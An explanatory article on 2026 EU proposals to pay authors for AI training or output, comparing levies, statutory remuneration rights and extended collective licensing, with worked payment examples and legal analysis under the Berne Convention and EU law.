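On 17 November, Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026). By the time the EU's culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, the group had grown to fifteen countries. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) lists Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain among them, and the German news site mobiFlip adds Poland. Their ministers want a legislative proposal as soon as possible and appropriate payment for authors and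 other rightholders. Wolfram Weimer, the German minister of state for culture, who led the initiative, also wants more transparency about training data and wants AI companies to keep lawful access to protected works.

In a more specific call reported on 3 December, thirteen countries asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Germany initiated this call too, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported.

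The numbers matter because the Council can adopt a copyright directive only if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. Fifteen governments would just meet the first condition, while thirteen would be too few. Six of the fifteen (Germany, France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria) have about 59% of the population, so the other nine could well bring the total to 65%. But a culture minister who signs a general appeal has not voted for any particular levy, and the digital minister in the same government may disagree.

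Twelve governments did not join the November initiative and fourteen did not join the December call, though some may just be waiting for the Commission's text. Opposition is easier to find outside the Council. Biga, whose policy brief Meta funded, argues that even today's opt-out deprives Europe of some of the economic growth that unrestricted mining would bring, and asks whether a stronger position for creators is worth that loss. Parliament, by contrast, wants rightholders to negotiate, so its March resolution rejected a flat fee for unrestricted training.

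### Two ideas from copyright scholars

Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor at the University of Amsterdam, would leave training free and charge for what AI produces. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* weighs payment for authors against society's interest in innovation and unbiased, high-quality AI. A charge on output would leave no gaps in the training data, because the developer would owe the same amount whichever works it used. European and foreign companies would pay on the same terms once they offered a system that could produce literary or artistic works.

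*Remuneration for AI Training* applies this idea to journalism. Both the companies that supply generative AI and the media companies that use it would pay, so a newspaper that had a chatbot write its football reports would owe money. Collecting societies would have to handle the payments and could send them straight to individual journalists. Under ordinary licences, by contrast, media companies with large archives might keep most of the income.

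Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia instead propose that developers pay for training. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining*, they want the EU to replace the exception for commercial mining with a statutory right for creators to be paid. Developers could still train without permission.

Their design is easier to justify as copyright because the payment follows the use of a protected work, whereas an output levy also applies to text that copies no one's work. But a right to payment for copying in the EU does not cover copying in the United States, so legislators would have to add a rule about models sold in Europe.

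### Mistral's levy

In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, proposed a levy on his own industry. He called the opt-out "unworkable in practice" and complained that American and Chinese competitors train under permissive copyright rules or none at all. Every commercial provider that places an AI model on the European market would pay a share of its revenue. Mistral suggested between 1.0% and 1.5%, AFP reported. The money would go into a central fund for new content and the cultural sector, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026).

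In return, providers would no longer be liable for training on material accessible on the web. They could still sign direct deals with rightholders.

Mistral has an interest in that exchange. A month earlier, the French news outlet Mediapart had accused it of training on works including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that some popular works appear in so many places online that they are difficult to exclude completely. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by American authors, and paying 1.5% of European revenue would be cheap protection against a claim of that size.

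A shield for everything "accessible on the web" could legalise training that is illegal today, such as training on a pirated novel posted online, which Article 4 does not allow. MLGTS, a Portuguese law firm, doubts that anyone can define "publicly available online" precisely enough to withstand a legal challenge, and asks who would supervise foreign providers. It also objects that nobody could trace the money from the fund to the works used in training, so independent creators might get nothing. Still, the firm thinks regulators could come to favour a fee that settles liability, because copyright lawsuits in Europe are hard to predict and expensive.

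### Open Future: a share of revenue in exchange for the opt-out

Open Future published the most detailed design on 10 November, as a contribution to the Commission's consultation. It consulted Mistral, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and others, but takes sole responsibility for the design. The paper builds on Mistral's idea and on Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), which is more concerned with keeping a healthy supply of public information than with individual creators' rights.

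A company that commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund. This would apply wherever the model was trained.

Rightholders would lose the Article 4 opt-out for publicly available content and get a statutory claim to payment instead. They could not sign this claim away, and only collective management organisations could collect the money. This would protect a freelance journalist with little bargaining power, whose newspaper might otherwise make her give up the payment to get work.

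Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media, which Open Future calls the stewards of public content. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* supports paying such bodies. It criticises an Indian government paper of December 2025 for including only registered rightholders in its proposal for a similar revenue-linked payment.

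Under Open Future's design, a newspaper could still keep its articles out of training by putting them behind a paywall or another access control, and it could then license them separately. Many newspapers want to keep their articles free for readers while charging developers, and today they can use an opt-out to do that. Under the design, they would have to either leave their pages open and receive a share of the fund, or close them and try to sell a licence. Retrieval would remain outside the scheme, so publishers could still bring claims over chatbot answers that retold their articles too closely.

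Researchers and developers who release open-source models would not pay. Payment would be due only when someone supplied such a model commercially. If a cloud company sold access to Apertus, for example, the company would presumably owe the money, not the Swiss AI Initiative.

Open Future leaves several points for discussion, including the size of the shares and exactly where to draw the line for open models. It also has to settle how to measure "deemed model access", which presumably covers companies that build their model into another product, such as a search engine with AI answers, and never sell access separately. Without such a rule, a company could avoid much of the levy by giving its model away and earning money from advertisements.

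Creative Commons also wants a levy to finance an information fund, which would support the open web, but it opposes pairing the levy with a right to remuneration for each rightholder.

### Germany: payment for generated content

Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, described another model at a copyright conference on 9 November. She wants payment to be due when AI generates content, whether or not a particular work is recognisable in it. On 27 November, dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reported that the German government had proposed a new European remuneration model to the Commission.

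Providers of generative AI services would pay collecting societies, which would pass the money on to rightholders. Only rightholders who let developers train on their works for free would get a share, according to Cornelißen. Those who objected could go on negotiating their own licences. The government also wants objections to be simpler and easier to verify. It would require anyone offering a model in the EU to prove compliance with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

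Hubig favoured charging for output partly because EU law applies to content generated in the EU, even if the training took place in America. She pointed to *GEMA v Suno*, in which the Munich court had to apply American law to training in America. Charging for output would also spare authors from having to prove that a developer had used their works.

The idea was already popular with the collecting societies that would handle the money. Robert Staats, an executive director of the German collecting society VG Wort, outlined a right to payment for AI output in November 2025, stressing that this was his personal opinion. GEMA told a committee of the German parliament in February 2026 that any payment model should include output. Cornelißen points out that collecting societies deduct their administrative costs from the money they distribute, so they would benefit from a large new source of income.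 There is no proof that the government took the idea from them.

The German government wants to charge for AI-generated content that competes with human works, but it has yet to explain which content counts. An advertising text or an illustration would clearly qualify. Computer code and a list of software tests are much harder to classify, although programmers are among the heaviest users of generative AI. Germany may also have to persuade its allies, because the December call concerns works used to develop AI, not the content AI generates.

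### Extended collective licensing

A collective licence ordinarily covers only the works of an organisation's members, but an extended licence also covers those of non-members unless they object. The Nordic countries have used extended licences since the 1960s, for instance for broadcasting. Article 12 of the CDSM Directive lets member states allow them in well-defined areas where getting permission from each owner would be too burdensome. The organisation must represent enough rightholders, publicise the licence, treat non-members equally and let them withdraw their works easily at any time.

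Collective licensing would keep a negotiated price while avoiding thousands of separate contracts. A collecting society could license every German newspaper article to a developer at once, including those of publishers that had never contacted the society.

Article 4 would limit the use of extended licences, though, because developers would need them only for works whose owners have opted out. Those owners would have to object a second time to stay out of the licence, while authors who never managed to opt out would still get nothing. Legislators could solve this by ending the exception for commercial training and relying on extended licences instead. But an Article 12 licence applies only in the member state that allows it, so a developer could train in Virginia without one.

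Authors do not necessarily welcome being included by default either. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it a few weeks later, after many authors and artists protested.

The main differences between the designs are:

| Design | What triggers payment | Who pays, and on what | Can the author refuse? | Who gets the money | Open models |
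|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben's output levy | Offering AI that produces literary or artistic works | AI providers, plus media companies in the version for journalism | No | Authors, through collecting societies | A media company running one itself could owe money |
| Geiger and Iaia's training right | Training on protected works | The developer, under a tariff | No | Creators | Depends on whether the law exempts them |
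| Mistral's levy | Supplying a model commercially in Europe | The provider, 1.0–1.5% of revenue | Not for works accessible on the web | A fund for new content and culture | A free release earns no revenue to charge |
| Open Future's fund | Supplying access to a model commercially in the EU | The supplier, a share of EU revenue from access | Only by restricting access | Authors, other rightholders and public bodies | Free until someone supplies them commercially |
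| Germany's output payment | Generating content in the EU | Providers of generative AI services | Yes, but they then get no share | Participating rightholders | Whoever runs the service would presumably pay |
| Extended collective licence | A licence to train | The developer, at a negotiated price | Yes | Members and covered non-members | Need a licence where no exception applies |

### One developer under two designs

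Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year from selling access to its model in the EU, and 500,000 authors and 10,000 publishers are eligible for payment. Neither Open Future nor the German government has announced a rate, so this example uses 1.5% for both, the top of Mistral's range.

In a hypothetical example of Open Future's design, public bodies get 30% of the fund, and authors and publishers share the rest equally. In a similar example of Germany's design, 60% of the developer's revenue comes from content that competes with human works, a fifth of authors and publishers have opted out, and the others share the money equally. All these figures are invented, and administrative costs would reduce the payments.

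| | Open Future | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts | €400 million | €240 million |
| Sum due | €6 million | €3.6 million |
| Public bodies | €1.8 million | €0 |
| Authors, in total | €2.1 million | €1.8 million |
| Publishers, in total | €2.1 million | €1.8 million |
| Each author | €4.20 | €4.50 |
| Each publisher | €210 | €225 |

The developer pays much less under the German design, but each participating author gets slightly more because public bodies take no share and fewer people claim. Collecting societies would not pay everyone the same amount, so the averages are only a rough guide to the size of the payments.

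In general, the average payment to an author is

r × R × a / N,

where r is the rate, R is the revenue that counts, a is the authors' share of the money and N is the number of authors. If all AI companies together earned €20 billion in the EU, Open Future's design would pay each author €210 a year under the same assumptions. That might matter to a poet, but it would not replace a lost illustration job. And N could be far larger than 500,000, since anyone who has written a blog post owns copyright in publicly available content. With 50 million claimants, the €210 would shrink to €2.10.

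A higher rate would help only to a limited extent. The rate would have to be about 36% for each of the 500,000 authors to receive €100 from this one developer.

Mistral's proposal would bring in the same €6 million but would not pay authors for their existing works. The money could instead support 300 new projects with grants of €20,000 each. Authors who got grants would benefit more, as would anyone who wants new work, but most authors whose works trained the model would receive nothing.

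### Would the treaties allow it?

The three-step test is hardest to pass for designs that end the right to refuse. Szpunar found that Article 4 passes partly because owners can object, while conceding that a market for training licences exists. Under Open Future's design, a newspaper that now sells training licences for its free articles would lose that business. A share of the fund could make the harm reasonable, but the design would still conflict with normal exploitation of the articles.

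Defenders reply that paywalled works would stay outside the fund, so publishers could still license them. They add that most web pages have no licensing market to damage because, as Open Future argues, individual deals could never cover them. This second answer is more convincing for a hobby blog than for a newspaper that already has a buyer for its work. Legislators might need to let such publishers leave the scheme without closing their pages to readers.

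The Berne Convention also forbids making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission told Parliament that any opt-out registry must not circumvent the EU's obligations under the convention. Critics could argue that a compulsory paywall is a formality too. A court might answer that a paywall is a way to sell access rather than an administrative step, but photographers who need people to see their pictures would still lose viewers if they had to use one to refuse AI training.

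Output payments do not by themselves take any right away from authors, so the three-step test is less of an obstacle, and the German design would keep the opt-out. But they need a justification other than copying, because the generated content may not reproduce anyone's work. In *Padawan*, the Court of Justice tied fair compensation to the harm that private copying causes. AI output can harm an illustrator's income, yet Szpunar repeats the traditional view that copyright does not protect against competition as such. The EU could create a separate right to payment that explicitly compensates for lost income, but it would have to defend this as a policy choice and could not claim that copyright already required it.

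The Berne Convention requires its members to give foreign authors the same copyright protection as their own nationals. If a payment counts as copyright remuneration, American novelists can probably claim it, and much of the money might leave Europe. The EU has already faced this problem in music. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled that a member state could not by itself exclude performers from outside the European Economic Area from the payment due when broadcasters play their recordings. The Commission's questionnaire now has a section on recordings by nationals of non-EU countries.

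Mistral's fund could avoid paying foreign authors if the EU treated it as support for European culture rather than as copyright remuneration. But a compulsory charge that gives rightholders no claim looks rather like a tax, and EU tax laws generally need every member state's agreement. Open Future's scheme gives rightholders individual claims, so it looks more like copyright. A qualified majority might then be enough to pass it, but foreign authors would have a stronger case for a share.

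### Higher prices and delayed releases

AI companies might pass the cost on to their customers. Cornelißen expects a charge on generated content to raise prices, and the German government warns in its paper that new rules could make the underlying AI models more expensive or less available.

A charge of 1.5% of revenue would add about 30 cents to a €20 monthly subscription if the company passed on the whole amount, though strong competition might force it to absorb some of that. A fixed fee for each output could do more damage. A free service that generates 100 million images a month and owes one cent for each would have to pay €1 million a month without earning anything from those users, and would probably limit free use. A percentage of revenue avoids this problem, but companies that offer AI for free and earn their money in other ways would pay little.

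A developer might also release its models late in Europe or not at all. If the company with €400 million in EU revenue made a €40 million profit on it, it would still have €34 million after a €6 million levy, and so little reason to leave. But a start-up with €15 million in revenue would owe €225,000 even if it made a loss, because the levy is charged on revenue rather than profit. Legislators could exempt the first few million euros of revenue, although large groups might then divide their sales among subsidiaries unless the law counted the subsidiaries' revenue together.

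Legal conditions seem more likely than a small levy to delay a release. Under the German proposal, a provider would have to prove that it complied with EU copyright law even when it trained its model in America. A company might launch elsewhere first if that meant checking billions of old files for valid opt-outs, but it would have much less reason to wait if a good copyright policy and a searchable dataset were enough. Mistral's and Open Future's designs would reduce the risk of delay, because developers would know what they owed and would no longer need to check individual opt-outs on open web pages.

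### Would authors actually get the money?

Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, published a paper in October 2026 asking who benefits when campaigners demand payment in the name of creators' human rights. She relies on an international covenant that protects the interests of a work's *author* (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the economic rights instead, so stronger copyright may raise their income without helping the people who created the work. A licence fee paid to a label is not a creator's human right merely because it comes from copyright.

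She also finds weaknesses in a general levy for culture and in an individual right to payment. In the worked example, a cultural fund can miss the authors whose works developers used, while an individual right can pay all of them, but only €4.20 each.

Guaranteeing authors a share, as Open Future proposes, is the most direct answer to the problem of publishers and labels. Under the German design, much would depend on the collecting societies' rules. Publishers can reasonably reply that they paid for the reporting and lose readers to AI as well, but this supports giving them a share of their own rather than the authors' share.

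Dividing the money among authors is harder because nobody can calculate how much each of millions of works contributed to a model. A scheme would need a cruder measure, such as the number of published articles or how many people read them. Counting articles would reward quantity, so someone could use a chatbot to publish thousands and collect a share. Counting readers would favour famous authors. Collecting societies could require proof of human authorship and limit each person's claims, but checking a claim for a few euros could cost more than the claim itself.

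Some rightholders will also object to the public share. In the example, authors would get €3 million instead of €2.1 million if libraries and the other public bodies received nothing. Open Future answers that models also depend on material these institutions collect and keep available, and that much of it has no living author to pay.

### What developers would have reason to do

| Design | Buy training licences | Disclose training data | Train abroad | Stay out of the EU |
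|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output levy | No reason | Little to fear | No reason | If the levy exceeds the profit there |
| Training right | No reason for covered works | Reason to hide works if the fee depends on them | Strong reason | Little reason if training abroad is free |
| Mistral's levy | Only for content outside the open web | Little to fear if the shield applies | No reason | If the levy exceeds the profit there |
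| Open Future's fund | For paywalled works | Little to fear about open pages | No reason | If the levy exceeds the profit there |
| Germany's output payment | For works whose owners opted out | Has to prove compliance | Little reason | If proof is too costly |
| Extended licence | Good reason if Article 4 no longer applies | Reason to hide works if the price depends on them | Strong reason | Little reason if training abroad is free |

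A charge on revenue gives a developer no reason to exclude the regional newspaper's council article from training, and less reason to write a vague summary of its training data. Under Open Future's design, the newspaper could not object to training on its open pages, so the developer's main risk in publishing an accurate list of websites would be revealing business secrets to competitors. The developer would still want to hide any use of paywalled or pirated material.

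The German design would divide rightholders. A publisher with an archive that developers cannot easily replace would opt out and sell licences, while a photographer with no chance of a deal would stay in and take the payment. A developer would then pay the collecting societies for its output and the large publishers for their archives, and would no doubt ask to deduct one payment from the other. If the law allowed this, each new deal with a large publisher would reduce the money left for the photographer.

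The proposals may affect negotiations before any of them becomes law. A developer that expects the EU to replace opt-outs with a small levy on its revenue has a reason not to sign a long licence to train on open web pages now, since it could soon use the same pages by paying the levy. A newspaper negotiating in 2027 might therefore want a short contract for training and a longer one for retrieval, because Open Future's scheme would not affect retrieval.
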